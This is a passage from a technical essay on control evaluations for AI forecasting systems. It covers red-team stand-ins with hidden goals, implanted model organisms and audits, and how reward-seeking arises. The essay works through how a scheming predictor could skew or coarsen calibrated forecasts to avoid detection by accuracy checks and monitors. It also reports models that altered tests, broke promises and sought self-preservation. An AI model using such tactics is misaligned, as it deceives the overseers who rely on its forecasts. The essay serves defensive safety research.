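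An honest forecaster as well informed as the predictor would be far more useful for comparison. Its advantage in log-likelihood would be about 0.068 per action, so the record would typically favour it by 100 to 1 after about 68 actions. However, a company with such a forecaster would not need the predictor. In a control evaluation, the honest baseline can serve as this forecaster, but after deployment the company probably has only the weaker model. Like zero-sum scoring, the comparison also fails if the two predictors share a hidden goal.

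### Logical consistency

The checks so far need outcomes, which may take years to arrive, while consistency checks only require asking more questions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the forecast.

Suppose a dam has a 16% risk of a serious fault by June and a 30% risk by December. A predictor that wants to prevent an inspection reports 2% for December but answers honestly for June. Its answers contradict each other, because any fault by June is also a fault by December. Paleka and colleagues, who developed such checks for language models, measure these contradictions by the risk-free profit a trader could make from them. In this case, the trader could buy a bet that pays $1 if there is a fault by December for 2 cents, sell the same bet for June for 16 cents, and gain at least 14 cents whatever happened.

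Rewording can also expose coarsening. If the predictor in the approval example uses the spelling of a file name to choose which risky actions to disguise, an evaluator can rename the file and see the forecast rise from 10% to 30%. A more careful predictor would base its choice on a detail that the evaluator cannot change without changing the action.

A predictor that lies consistently, for example by reporting 1% for June and 2% for December, passes these checks. The stand-in's false claims in the bank example were consistent in the same way. Consistency checks make a lying predictor coordinate more answers, but they are least effective against the coordinated errors that Bengio and colleagues consider most dangerous. Honest predictors also contradict themselves by mistake, so the evaluator needs to compare the predictor's rate of contradictions with the honest baseline's.

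### How many answers it takes to notice

A predictor may also distort so few answers that its average accuracy hardly changes. Suppose it answers 99% of questions honestly, and on the other 1% it reports 70% when the true probability is 50%. The evaluator has an honest forecast for every question and subtracts the honest forecasts' Brier score from the predictor's.

For the honest answers the difference is zero. For a shifted answer it is −0.16 if the event happens and 0.24 if it does not, or 0.04 on average. Over all questions the average difference is only 0.0004, with a standard deviation of about 0.0204. It equals two standard errors when

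0.0004 = 2 × 0.0204 / √n, which gives n ≈ 10,400.

At 480 questions a year, the ministry would need almost 22 years. Even then, the measured gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that chance to four in five would take about twice as many questions.

More generally, if the predictor shifts a share s of its answers by d where the true probability is q, the number of questions is about

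n ≈ (4/s) × (1 + 4q(1 − q)/d²).

Shifting one answer in a thousand instead of one in a hundred raises the number to 104,000.

These figures assume an honest forecast for every question. Suppose the evaluator knows only the average score an honest predictor should get, and the true probability is 20% on all the unaffected questions. Chance then adds so much noise that the evaluator would need about 1.4 million questions.

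An evaluator who knew which answers were shifted could score only those, about 104 of the 10,400. Comparing the 70% forecasts with how often the events happened would take even fewer answers. With 25 shifted answers, the expected gap between forecast and frequency is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 10.

An evaluator who has to search for the affected group needs more evidence. Among 1,000 groups of honest answers, about 45 would differ from their forecasts by more than two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to four standard errors removes nearly all these false alarms, but detecting a shift then requires about 100 shifted answers in the same group.

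Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance on rare, important questions. One per cent of the ministry's questions is about five a year, and those five could concern the dams in greatest danger. Before the test begins, the evaluator should list the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm, include many versions of them and report their results separately. In a simulation with known probabilities, the evaluator can see even a single 20-point shift at once. The red team can also reveal afterwards which answers it shifted, so the evaluator can count how many the monitoring flagged.

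## Building stand-ins: experiments with models given a hidden goal

If a stand-in pursues its hidden goal badly, almost any safeguards will look good. The theorems about coarsening and performative forecasts describe forecasters that know the true probabilities and pursue their goals without mistakes. But a red team has to produce its stand-in with a calculation, a prompt or a training run, and each of these can go wrong.

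### What a good stand-in needs

As the approval example showed, a predictor that knows less has less to hide, so the stand-in should forecast as well as the real one. The red team should measure this skill separately from the accuracy of the released answers, because the hidden goal makes those answers less accurate. To measure it, the team can reward the stand-in for accuracy alone and score it on questions that the real predictor has also answered.

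The released answers should then have about the same calibration and loss as the real predictor's. Developers would reject a much less accurate predictor in ordinary testing, so they would learn little about the system they would deploy from studying an attack by such a predictor.

The stand-in has the same outputs as the real predictor and must use what its builders know about the safeguards and the readers. If the real predictor keeps no memory between questions, neither does the stand-in. Bengio and colleagues count this lack of memory as a protection against plans that require memory. A stand-in without memory cannot follow a plan to distort one answer a month, because it has no record of whether it has already done so. It can still follow a fixed rule, such as distorting every answer about a particular dam.

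### A price on inaccuracy

The red team can write the stand-in's objective as

U(Q) = E[G] − λ × (L(Q) − L₀).

Here G measures how far the stand-in Q achieves its goal, L(Q) is the expected loss of its forecasts, and L₀ is the loss it would have if it reported honestly. λ is the weight given to inaccuracy. A stand-in with a very high λ is honest, while one with λ = 0 ignores accuracy. The evaluator measures G with the safeguards running, so the formula needs no extra term for getting caught. For example, G falls if a monitor causes the scaffold to withhold the answers that matter for the goal.

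In the approval example, where the company's limit is 10%, G is the share of actions approved and L is the average Brier score. Reporting 10% for an action with a true risk of r adds (r − 0.10)² to the expected score for that action. The stand-in therefore gains by disguising the action if

λ(r − 0.10)² < 1, or r < 0.10 + 1/√λ.

The next table shows approvals and harms per hundred proposals, assuming that the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 50% and that the company's limit is the only safeguard.

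| Price λ | Highest risk disguised | Actions approved | Expected harms | Added Brier score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | none | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 400 | 15% | 30 | 2.25 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 20% | 40 | 4.0 | 0.0007 |
| 25 | 30% | 60 | 9.0 | 0.0053 |
| 6.25 | 50% | 100 | 25.0 | 0.0427 |

The first distortions add the least loss, because the added loss grows with the square of the distance from the limit. At λ = 400 the stand-in more than doubles the harms, while its Brier score rises by only 0.0001 from an honest score of 0.167. Its forecasts are not quite calibrated, since the disguised actions cause harm in 12.5% of cases rather than the forecast 10%. But the company would need about 700 disguised actions, which would take about 7,000 proposals, before this gap reached two standard errors.

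Running the evaluation at several values of λ shows how much the safeguards depend on accuracy checks. If harm stays below the pass mark even at λ = 0, the safeguards work without accuracy checks. If harm exceeds the mark only when the loss is conspicuously high, the safeguards depend partly on those checks, which must stay in place after deployment. If harm is already high when the added loss is tiny, as in the table, better accuracy checks will not help much.

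### Matching the loss band

Bengio and colleagues propose a related way to look for evidence against their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. They divide the possible values of the training loss into narrow bands of equal width, and their safety theorem applies only if dangerous predictors make up a tiny share of every band.

Developers would randomly initialize many networks to see which losses occur before training, and train many networks independently to see which losses occur during it. A red team would then search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss, especially those where training runs tend to end. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking whether, within a band, quantities available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, training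 could favour the dangerous ones by accident.

A red team that has trained one dangerous predictor can make thousands more by slightly changing its weights, so the number of dangerous predictors it finds doesn't indicate their share of the band. Random sampling could estimate that share, but only coarsely. If 1,000 independent samples contain no dangerous predictor, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.3%. In an illustration by Bengio and colleagues, a predictor causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 exchanges with each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. Under a crude independence assumption, the share of such predictors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which no feasible sample could distinguish from one in a million.

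A control evaluation can use loss bands to check that the developer could not have rejected the stand-in for its loss. This holds if the stand-in's loss is in the same band as the real predictor's. To choose the width of the band, the developer can train several predictors from different random starting points and measure how much their losses vary.

In the table above, even a band only 0.001 wide could contain both the honest predictor and the stand-in that causes four times as much harm. Training loss also averages over many subjects. If 1% of the training questions concern approvals, the stand-in that multiplies the harms by nine adds only about 0.00005 to the overall loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety-relevant questions at least a minimum weight, which limits this dilution. The evaluator should still compare losses on the dangerous questions separately.

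### Calculating, instructing or training

In a small decision problem, the red team can calculate the best coarsening exactly. It lists the true probabilities, the permitted forecasts and the reader's response to each forecast. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find what share of the cases with each true probability should receive each forecast. The calibration condition and the penalty for extra Brier score can both be included in the linear program.

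For the approval example with two levels of risk, the calculation gives 84 approvals per hundred, as before. In the example with 60 safer and 40 riskier dams, a stand-in whose hidden goal is to prevent inspections can report the average risk, about 13%, for every dam. These reports are calibrated, but the ministry inspects none of the dams because 13% is below its 20% limit.

A calculated stand-in shows the most that any calibrated predictor could achieve against readers who respond in the assumed way. It cannot write a persuasive explanation or exploit a weakness that nobody included in the model.

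Instructing a capable language model is quicker. The red team describes the goal and the safeguards in a prompt and lets the model answer the questions. If the attack succeeds, the safeguards have a weakness, even if the goal was artificial. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may refuse, make only a weak attempt at the goal, or forecast badly when it has a second task. It may also treat the instruction as a test, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observed in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

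The red team can avoid the loss of skill by wrapping the real predictor. It collects the predictor's forecasts, asks the instructed model which to change and by how much, and applies the changes with ordinary code. The stand-in then has exactly the real predictor's knowledge, if that predictor is honest. However, it can't be used to test safeguards that inspect the internal activity of the predictor's network, because the goal is outside that network.

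Training puts the goal into the network itself and may produce distortions that nobody on the red team thought of. It also takes the most resources of any method, because the stand-in needs simulated readers who can respond to a very large number of forecasts. The stand-in may learn to exploit quirks of the simulated readers that real readers do not have. With a design like the Scientist AI, the training also has to cover the questions about harm, so that the stand-in's lies to the guardrail are consistent with its other answers.

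### Predictors that learned to manipulate

Hudson ran the experiment closest to training a stand-in for a predictor. In the toy environment, eight variables describe the situation, and a decision-maker chooses among eight actions with eight possible outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network supplies the true probabilities. The predictor forecasts the outcomes of every action. The decision-maker also has random preferences, and is more likely to take an action if the forecast for it looks good by those preferences.

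Hudson rewarded the predictors only for accuracy about the action taken. The training algorithm could take into account how a forecast changed the decision-maker's choice, and the predictors learned to steer that choice towards actions whose outcomes were easy to forecast. They became very accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

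The manipulation reinforced itself. Once the forecast for an action was badly wrong, the predictor could protect its score by keeping people from taking that action, so training discouraged any correction that would have made the action more attractive.

Hudson compared this with two forms of zero-sum training, which rewards a predictor only for being more accurate than a rival. In one, the rival was an identical copy. In the other, both predictors were versions of the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so their predictions differed slightly. Both forms prevented the manipulation, and the decision-maker's results continued to improve.

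A second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Both forms of zero-sum training reduced the manipulation, as did ordinary training that hid the predictor's influence from the algorithm. Zero-sum training with slightly different rivals reduced it faster and by more than the ordinary training did, and the difference was statistically significant. Hudson found no major changes with a different decision rule, with the Brier score or with more than two predictors.

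A red team could use the same set-up with the objective U(Q) instead of accuracy. It would need simulated readers, because the training algorithm must calculate how a small change in a forecast alters the reader's choice. Hudson's zero-sum scoring may not work on such a stand-in, because a predictor that accepts a worse score can defeat it.

### Language models with implanted behaviours

Researchers have more experience with hidden behaviours in chat models. They call a model with an implanted behaviour a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

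In 2025, Marks and colleagues built one of the best-known models with a hidden goal. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes its construction. Marks and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is out of place. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. In tests on other material, the model showed a general tendency to seek high scores from reward models. A red team can likewise leave some cases out of training, to test whether the stand-in has learned a goal or just a list of habits.

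Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to find the model's hidden objective, and three succeeded. Asking the model is less reliable. When Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tried to make it answer honestly about its goals, prompting achieved an honesty rate of 10%, and further training on unrelated examples of honesty achieved 36%. The researchers are unsure how well the model knows its own goal, so neither figure is necessarily close to the highest rate possible. A control evaluation avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rely on the model confessing.

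How easily an audit finds a behaviour depends heavily on how researchers implanted it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team implanted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour.

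An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in an average of 51.3% of runs for the combination of training methods that was easiest to investigate and 22.2% for the hardest, although the same 14 behaviours were used in both. Against the hardest models, the investigator did worse with nine of its twelve extra tools than with ordinary conversation.

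A red team that uses only one training method may therefore learn more about that method than about the safeguards, so it should build stand-ins using several methods. The audit figures are probably too optimistic for predictors, because the best tools in *AuditBench* collected large amounts of free text from the models. A predictor that returns only probabilities gives an auditor much less information.

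### Damage from the implant

Implanting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism*. They re-examined two other collections from 2026, including Pando, a set of small models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car with certain features, according to a hidden rule. These models are closer to predictors than the chat models are. In a sample of 80, the quality of general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. On a similar scale, the naturalness of the written reasoning had fallen to 46.7%. Both measures recovered significantly when Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

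This kind of damage changes what an audit finds. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared 19 models with harmless quirks in the other collection, the Model Organism Lottery. A tool that reads a network's internal activity revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A damaged model can make the tool look worse than it is. Other training methods make such tools look better than they are, because they leave an obvious trace of the implanted behaviour in the network.

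Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend installing the behaviour as strongly as possible while keeping general ability and naturalness above fixed minimums. This is close to the objective U(Q), with a limit on the damage in place of a price. They also average the weights of the original and the altered model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original + q × altered, with q between 0 and 1.

The behaviour is absent at q = 0 and at full strength at q = 1. If the original is the real predictor, the red team can lower q until the stand-in's loss is in the same band as the original's, and then check that the stand-in still pursues its goal effectively.

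For a new collection, Wang, Bau and Wallace gave medical question-answering models biases about patients' gender, age or race, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They tested each model on pairs of cases that differed only in the relevant characteristic. A similar test could check a stand-in whose hidden goal is to protect one dam from inspection. Its forecast should change when only the dam's identity changes, and its forecasts for other dams should match the honest baseline.

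### Poor stand-in or good safeguards?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI had a similar problem interpreting weak results. They wanted to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. For the other, they swapped the preferences. A model that follows the grader should write different code in the two cases.

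To check the method, the researchers built three stand-ins from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One had the goal of pleasing the grader, another of pleasing users, and the third of pleasing OpenAI's leadership. For each stand-in, they first instructed the model to serve the chosen party and kept the runs in which its final action served that party. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if the goal were its own, and trained the model on the rewritten runs.

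On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified all three goals. When the grader and the users disagreed about one feature of the code, the grader-pleasing model's use of it differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the stand-in, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and separate checks had shown that the user-pleasing goal was the least firmly learned of the three.

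Without those separate checks, they could not have told a weak goal from a faulty measurement. They also had to revise the documents and training many times, and warn that a null result with a new model could be due to a poor set-up. The models sometimes recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but did not apply it in a task. A red team therefore cannot rely on direct questions to show that its stand-in will use facts about the safeguards.

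Several checks can help an evaluator interpret a weak result:

- **Switch the safeguards off.** If the stand-in still does little harm, the safeguards do not explain the weak result.
- **Compare it with the calculated optimum.** In the approval example with two levels of risk, honesty gives 60 approvals and the best coarsening gives 84. A trained stand-in that gets 66 has achieved only a quarter of the possible gain.
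- **Change the incentive.** If the company lowers its limit from 10% to 5% and tells the stand-in, the disguised forecasts should fall as well. A reversed goal should shift forecasts in the opposite direction.
- **Increase the effort.** If doubling the training or the number of attempts still raises the harm noticeably, the red team has not finished.

The first check needs a simulation or a recorded set of questions, because nobody should expose real readers to an unguarded stand-in.

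### Do implanted goals resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that an implanted goal may have little in common with one that arises in training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, set out this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they distinguish habitual deception from deception based on what someone else believes. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens doors. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs and would stop if bluffing no longer worked.

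A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a conditioned response, without intending to deceive. A model instructed to deceive may only be playing a role. Even if a model has learned to get biased loan assessments past a monitor, it is unclear whether it plans to do so. Smith and colleagues argue that further training does not avoid these ambiguities. They recommend changing the model's beliefs and situation and observing whether its behaviour adapts.

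Some researchers who build such models share the concern. Højmark and colleagues think the small number of examples they used probably created surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrowly implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

The usual defence of implanted goals is that misalignment that arises by itself is harder to study. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) argues that researchers often do not know the truth about such misalignment and have trouble controlling other influences on it. When they implant a behaviour, they know what there is to find. This is a good reason to start with implanted goals, but it does not show that the results carry over to other goals.

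Models provide better evidence when nobody has deliberately built the behaviour in question into them. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the work. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished work, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version did so in 40% and 24% of runs, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the two versions. The gap also grew in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

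The nonprofit Redwood Research supplied two more models, which it had trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to alter the tests instead of solving the tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

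These results suggest that goal-like tendencies can arise from ordinary rewards, as they did in Hudson's predictors. But the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and neither o3 nor Redwood's models are predictors. Consequence-invariant training would also exclude the rewards that shaped Hudson's predictors, so a goal in the Scientist AI would have to arise another way.

The objection is less serious for control evaluations than for deception detectors, which have to recognize the state of a network that is deceiving someone. A safeguard that sees only answers has to limit the damage they do, and a forecast of 10% for a dangerous action does the same damage whether it comes from a plan, a habit or a calculation. The calculated stand-in has no motives, but it still gives the worst case for calibrated forecasts in its small problem.

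The origin of the goal still matters when readers or safeguards change. A predictor that really pursues a goal may adapt, whereas a trained habit may stop working. Building a new stand-in for every round and checking that it responds to changed incentives reduces this problem.

Safeguards that read the network's internal activity are harder to test with stand-ins, because success against implanted goals is weak evidence that they would recognize a goal that arose in training. The evaluator should therefore also run the test with these monitors switched off, and pass the system only if the remaining safeguards are enough.

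## Choosing the hidden goals of the stand-ins

A red team could give a stand-in almost any goal, but an evaluation can test only a few. The simplest choice is to cause the harm event, because a stand-in that causes as much of that harm as possible seems to cover every other goal too.

### Harm as the goal

Let S be the set of strategies open to a predictor with a certain amount of knowledge, certain permitted outputs, certain safeguards around it and a limit on its loss. A strategy specifies the predictor's answer to every question. Whatever a predictor's goal G is, the strategy s_G that serves it best belongs to S, so

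P(H | s_G) ≤ max over s in S of P(H | s).

The right-hand side is the risk from a perfect stand-in whose goal is the harm event H. If that risk is below the pass mark, the risk from a stand-in with any other goal is too, so nobody has to guess which goals training might produce.

In the approval example, the company approves any action with a forecast risk of at most 10%. A calibrated predictor that maximizes harm then causes 8.4 harms per hundred proposals, the same number as a predictor that maximizes approvals.

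Both goals need the same limit on loss, and a common price on inaccuracy does not provide one. When the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 50%, a stand-in that valued each approval at one point caused 9.0 harms per hundred proposals at a price of λ = 25. At the same price, a stand-in that values each harm at one point gains only r by disguising an action with risk r. It therefore disguises the action only if

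25(r − 0.10)² < r, or r < 0.186,

and it causes 3.5 harms. If both may instead add up to 0.0053 to their Brier score, both disguise risks of up to 30% and cause 9.0 harms. The red team should therefore fix the permitted loss, or keep lowering the price until the harm-seeking stand-in uses all of it.

### How the argument can fail

The inequality applies to the best possible strategy, but a red team has only the best one it found. Harm is a hard goal to train on because it is rare. If it occurs in 0.1% of runs, a thousand runs contain about one success to learn from.

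*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding choices that turn out well, can make a model less likely to make a good choice that was rare in its earlier training data. The models in its experiments could use a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer, which was sometimes better. When the switch was rare in the earlier data, reinforcement learning cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Nine out of ten runs in one set-up learned to use the hammer when the switch made up one in 23 decisions in that data.

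A stand-in could lose a rare but effective attack in the same way. To prevent this, the red team can start it off with examples of successful attacks, or reward a more common step towards the harm, such as a missed inspection of a dangerous dam. A stand-in rewarded for missed inspections has a nominally different goal, but it may cause more dam failures than one rewarded for the failures themselves.

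A goal other than causing harm may also be easier to pursue unnoticed. Suppose the company stops using the predictor once harms among approved actions exceed the forecast rate by two standard errors. An impatient harm-seeking stand-in reports 10% for every action, and 13.2% of them cause harm. The company notices after about 350 approvals and 46 harms. If the stand-in is instead a calibrated predictor whose goal is to get actions approved, harms match its forecasts, so the company keeps using it and it causes about 420 harms over 5,000 proposals. A perfect harm-seeker would have copied this predictor, but an evaluator who saw only the impatient one might conclude that the monitoring works.

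For a similar reason, we can't use the share of a harm-seeking stand-in's answers that a monitor flags to estimate the share it would flag if the stand-in had a different goal. A monitor that looks for understated risks may catch most of them and still miss a predictor that overstates risks.

The most serious gap is a harm that the definition of the harm event doesn't cover. Suppose the predictor's hidden goal is to have useful actions blocked. It reports a risk of 13.2% for every action, which is the true average, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The company blocks everything, including the 60 safer actions. The harm event never occurs, so a measure that treats inaction as harmless records no harm. But the company loses 48 units per hundred proposals compared with honest forecasts, the same loss as with the predictor that maximizes approvals.

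The predictor can also block every action without giving them all the same forecast. If it reports 11% for the 60 safer actions and about 28 of the riskier ones, and 30% for the rest, its expected Brier score is 0.1109 instead of 0.1146. The predictor with the opposite goal reported 10% for the safer actions and 24 of the riskier ones, so the two sets of forecasts look almost the same.

### Writing the harm event

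Bengio and colleagues give three examples of harm events:

- **Escape from oversight:** the system makes it harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by persuading operators to disable monitoring.
- **Concentration of resources or influence:** a single actor, which may be the system or a third party, gains more economic, computational or political resources than a set threshold allows.
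- **Harm to users:** a mental-health chatbot, whose replies the predictor is supposed to check, severely harms a given number of users who were healthy at first.

A predictor that merely blocks useful work causes none of these. To cover it, the company could add an event such as "fewer than half of the safe actions went ahead" and build a stand-in to bring that about. Testing two events separately still gives a limit on their combined risk, because

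P(H₁ or H₂) ≤ max P(H₁) + max P(H₂).

Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say their design can work with an imperfect definition, because the harm event affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. But a stand-in whose goal is to cause that event optimizes against the definition. If the event is that one company controls 30% of a market, the stand-in might find a company at 29.9% and help it reach 30%. The judge should therefore read the worst runs and discount any in which the event occurred only on a technicality. Many such runs suggest that the definition needs rewriting before the next round.

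### Goals a predictor might acquire

If a harm-seeking stand-in exceeds the pass mark, the developer learns that the safeguards can fail, but not whether they would fail against a predictor with a goal that training is likely to produce. Testing stand-ins with plausible goals helps the developer find out.

In the approval example, different goals lead to very different behavior. A predictor that wants approval from the people who ask will tell them their actions are safe enough to go ahead, so it behaves like the approval-maximizer. One that wants a more predictable world may prefer that nobody changes the company's systems, and block every action. A predictor that wants a better score may do no damage. If the company scores forecasts only for approved actions, actions with a 2% risk give a better average Brier score than actions with a 30% risk, so the predictor has an incentive to let only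 the safer ones through.

| Goal of a calibrated predictor | Actions approved | Expected harms | Value to the company |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (honest) | 60 | 1.2 | 48 |
| Cause harm | 84 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Please whoever asks | 84 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Make the world more predictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get a better score on approved actions | 60 | 1.2 | 48 |

In this example, flattery does as much damage as malice. Score-seeking is harmless here only because of the set-up. In the intensive-care example, it led doctors to withhold effective treatment.

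Imitated human drives are harder to turn into a stand-in because they are vague. Self-preservation is probably the easiest to specify. A predictor with this drive would exaggerate the risk of any action that would replace it and forecast poor performance by its competitors. The test has to include questions about such actions or competitors, or the goal won't affect the stand-in's predictions.

The same applies to goals that help achieve almost any other goal. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues cite arguments and case studies suggesting that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge in AI agents whatever goal they start with. One stand-in with the goal of reducing oversight could then represent many predictors with different final goals. In the ministry's case, it might forecast that an audit of its answers would find nothing. This argument is weaker for a predictor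 with a small goal, such as keeping engineers away from one dam, because extra resources would hardly help it achieve that goal.

### What training seems to favour

Most of the evidence about likely goals comes from reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that several goals would lead to equally good behaviour in training, so the reward alone cannot determine which one a model acquires. A model's goal might be to get reward for its current task, to get credit for its current action, or to be the model that developers choose to deploy. A schemer with a long-term aim would score just as well, but it also needs to believe that good behaviour serves its aim only for now. Training never uses that belief, so the belief may fade.

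One stand-in worth including is a model whose hidden goal is to be deployed. Redwood argues that developers who train away visible reward-seeking may end up with this kind of model instead, and it is harder to notice because it will give up reward to stay in use. As a predictor, it would answer honestly on anything the developers were likely to check, but skew its forecasts about whether they should keep using it.

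*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when reward-seeking would spread. On each attempt at a task, an AI either thinks about what the grader will reward or simply tries to do the task. Thinking about the grader becomes more common if it earns more reward, or if the AI gets better at it faster. This habit can carry over to all tasks, whereas a skill learned on one task may help little on others. With enough different tasks, the habit can become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

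This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. The model also sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes the two kinds of skill improve independently, which its author calls unrealistic.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general, quantitative framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They verified it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Prediction is about as varied as a task can be, since the questions cover every subject. A developer who rewarded a predictor for its raters' approval would therefore have particular reason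 to test a stand-in that seeks approval.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which behaviours that a model tries early can become locked in ahead of others that earn a similar reward. The goal that emerges may therefore depend on habits from earlier training as well as on variety. For most language models, those habits come from human text.

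Experiments with real models fit this picture, though they are better evidence of tendencies than of goals. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned, without being told to, to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games, including one in which they could tamper with the reward and one in which they evaluated themselves. In the key-and-hammer experiments, reinforcement learning improved the models' choices but moved the probabilities implied by their bets away from the best available beliefs, because the reward depended only on the choices. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more responsive to its grader's presumed preferences as training continued.

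Consequence-invariant training would exclude rewards of this kind. The full Scientist AI design also does not start from an existing language model, which removes another source of human habits. But Bengio and colleagues expect that early experiments might start from one, and these prototypes could inherit reward-seeking or imitated drives. For a predictor trained exactly as the design requires, there is little evidence for any particular goal, so plausibility is a weaker guide to choosing a stand-in's goal, and the harm event matters more.

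### Goals drawn at random

Choosing goals at random avoids relying on the red team's imagination. For the ministry, the red team could give each of the 40 dams a random weight between −1 and 1, and have the stand-in try to maximize the weighted sum of extra inspections. Since the blue team cannot know the weights in advance, it cannot tune its safeguards to them.

If none of 60 such stand-ins exceeds the pass mark, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of goals drawn this way would. However, this percentage applies only to goals the red team draws at random, and training may produce very different ones. Random goals are also rarely very harmful. If four dams are in real danger, only one random goal in 16 gives all four negative weights. Random goals are therefore more useful for finding surprises than for showing how much harm is possible.

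### Matched opposites

An evaluator can also build stand-ins in pairs with opposite goals. For example, one is built to steer a repair contract to firm A, and the other to firm B. Comparing the two cancels out any side effect they share, such as lower accuracy, and the remaining difference is due to steering.

Bengio and colleagues use a related idea to define a disinterested predictor. A *consequence shuffle*, written σ, relabels the possible futures. It leaves the past alone, and the prior must give every event the same probability as its relabelled version. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

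Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In their random-walk example, a released forecast between 25% and 75% sets the chance of a step to the right. The shuffle swaps left and right by reversing the random draws behind each step and replacing every released forecast q with 1 − q, so position z becomes −z.

Let F(z) be the forecast probability of a step to the right from position z. Invariance requires F(z) = 1 − F(−z). The pull to the right is b(z) = F(z) − ½, so

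b(−z) = −b(z), and b(0) = 0.

A predictor whose goal is to reach +50 forecasts 75% at both position 10 and position −10, a pull of +0.25 at each. Invariance means that a disinterested predictor can have this pull at 10 only if it has an equal pull towards −50 at −10, where it would forecast 25%.

Bengio and colleagues note that the shuffle does not protect a target that it leaves in place, such as position 0. They also note that the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles move the target to separate counterparts that the predictor's language can describe, but they do not analyse this dependence.

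More symmetry helps. In a variant where the positions form a ring and a random draw sets the starting point, shuffles can rotate the ring, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any position. These conclusions also depend on the prior. The mirror argument works only because the example's prior treats all possible released forecasts as equally likely.

In a control evaluation, two stand-ins with targets of +50 and −50 would be easy to tell apart, because after 100 steps their average positions would be close to those targets, with a standard deviation of about 9. Real questions rarely have such symmetric opposites. For example, the prior gives very different probabilities to a dam failing and a dam standing. In the approval example, one goal leads to 8.4 harms and its opposite to none.

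Evaluators can create a symmetry where none exists. In a simulation, they could take two dams with the same design, age and inspection record, and toss a coin to decide which to call North and which South. They would then give one stand-in the goal of helping North escape inspection, and the other the same goal for South. Bengio and colleagues warn that invariance is hard to test from outside, because somebody has to find a shuffle that exposes the violation. Swapping the two names is one such shuffle, so the evaluators can also give the real predictor both versions and check whether its forecasts depend on the inspection records or the names.

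### Short-term and long-term goals

A goal's time horizon affects when a stand-in attacks. In reinforcement learning, the usual measure of an action's value is its *return*, the sum of later rewards with a discount for delay:

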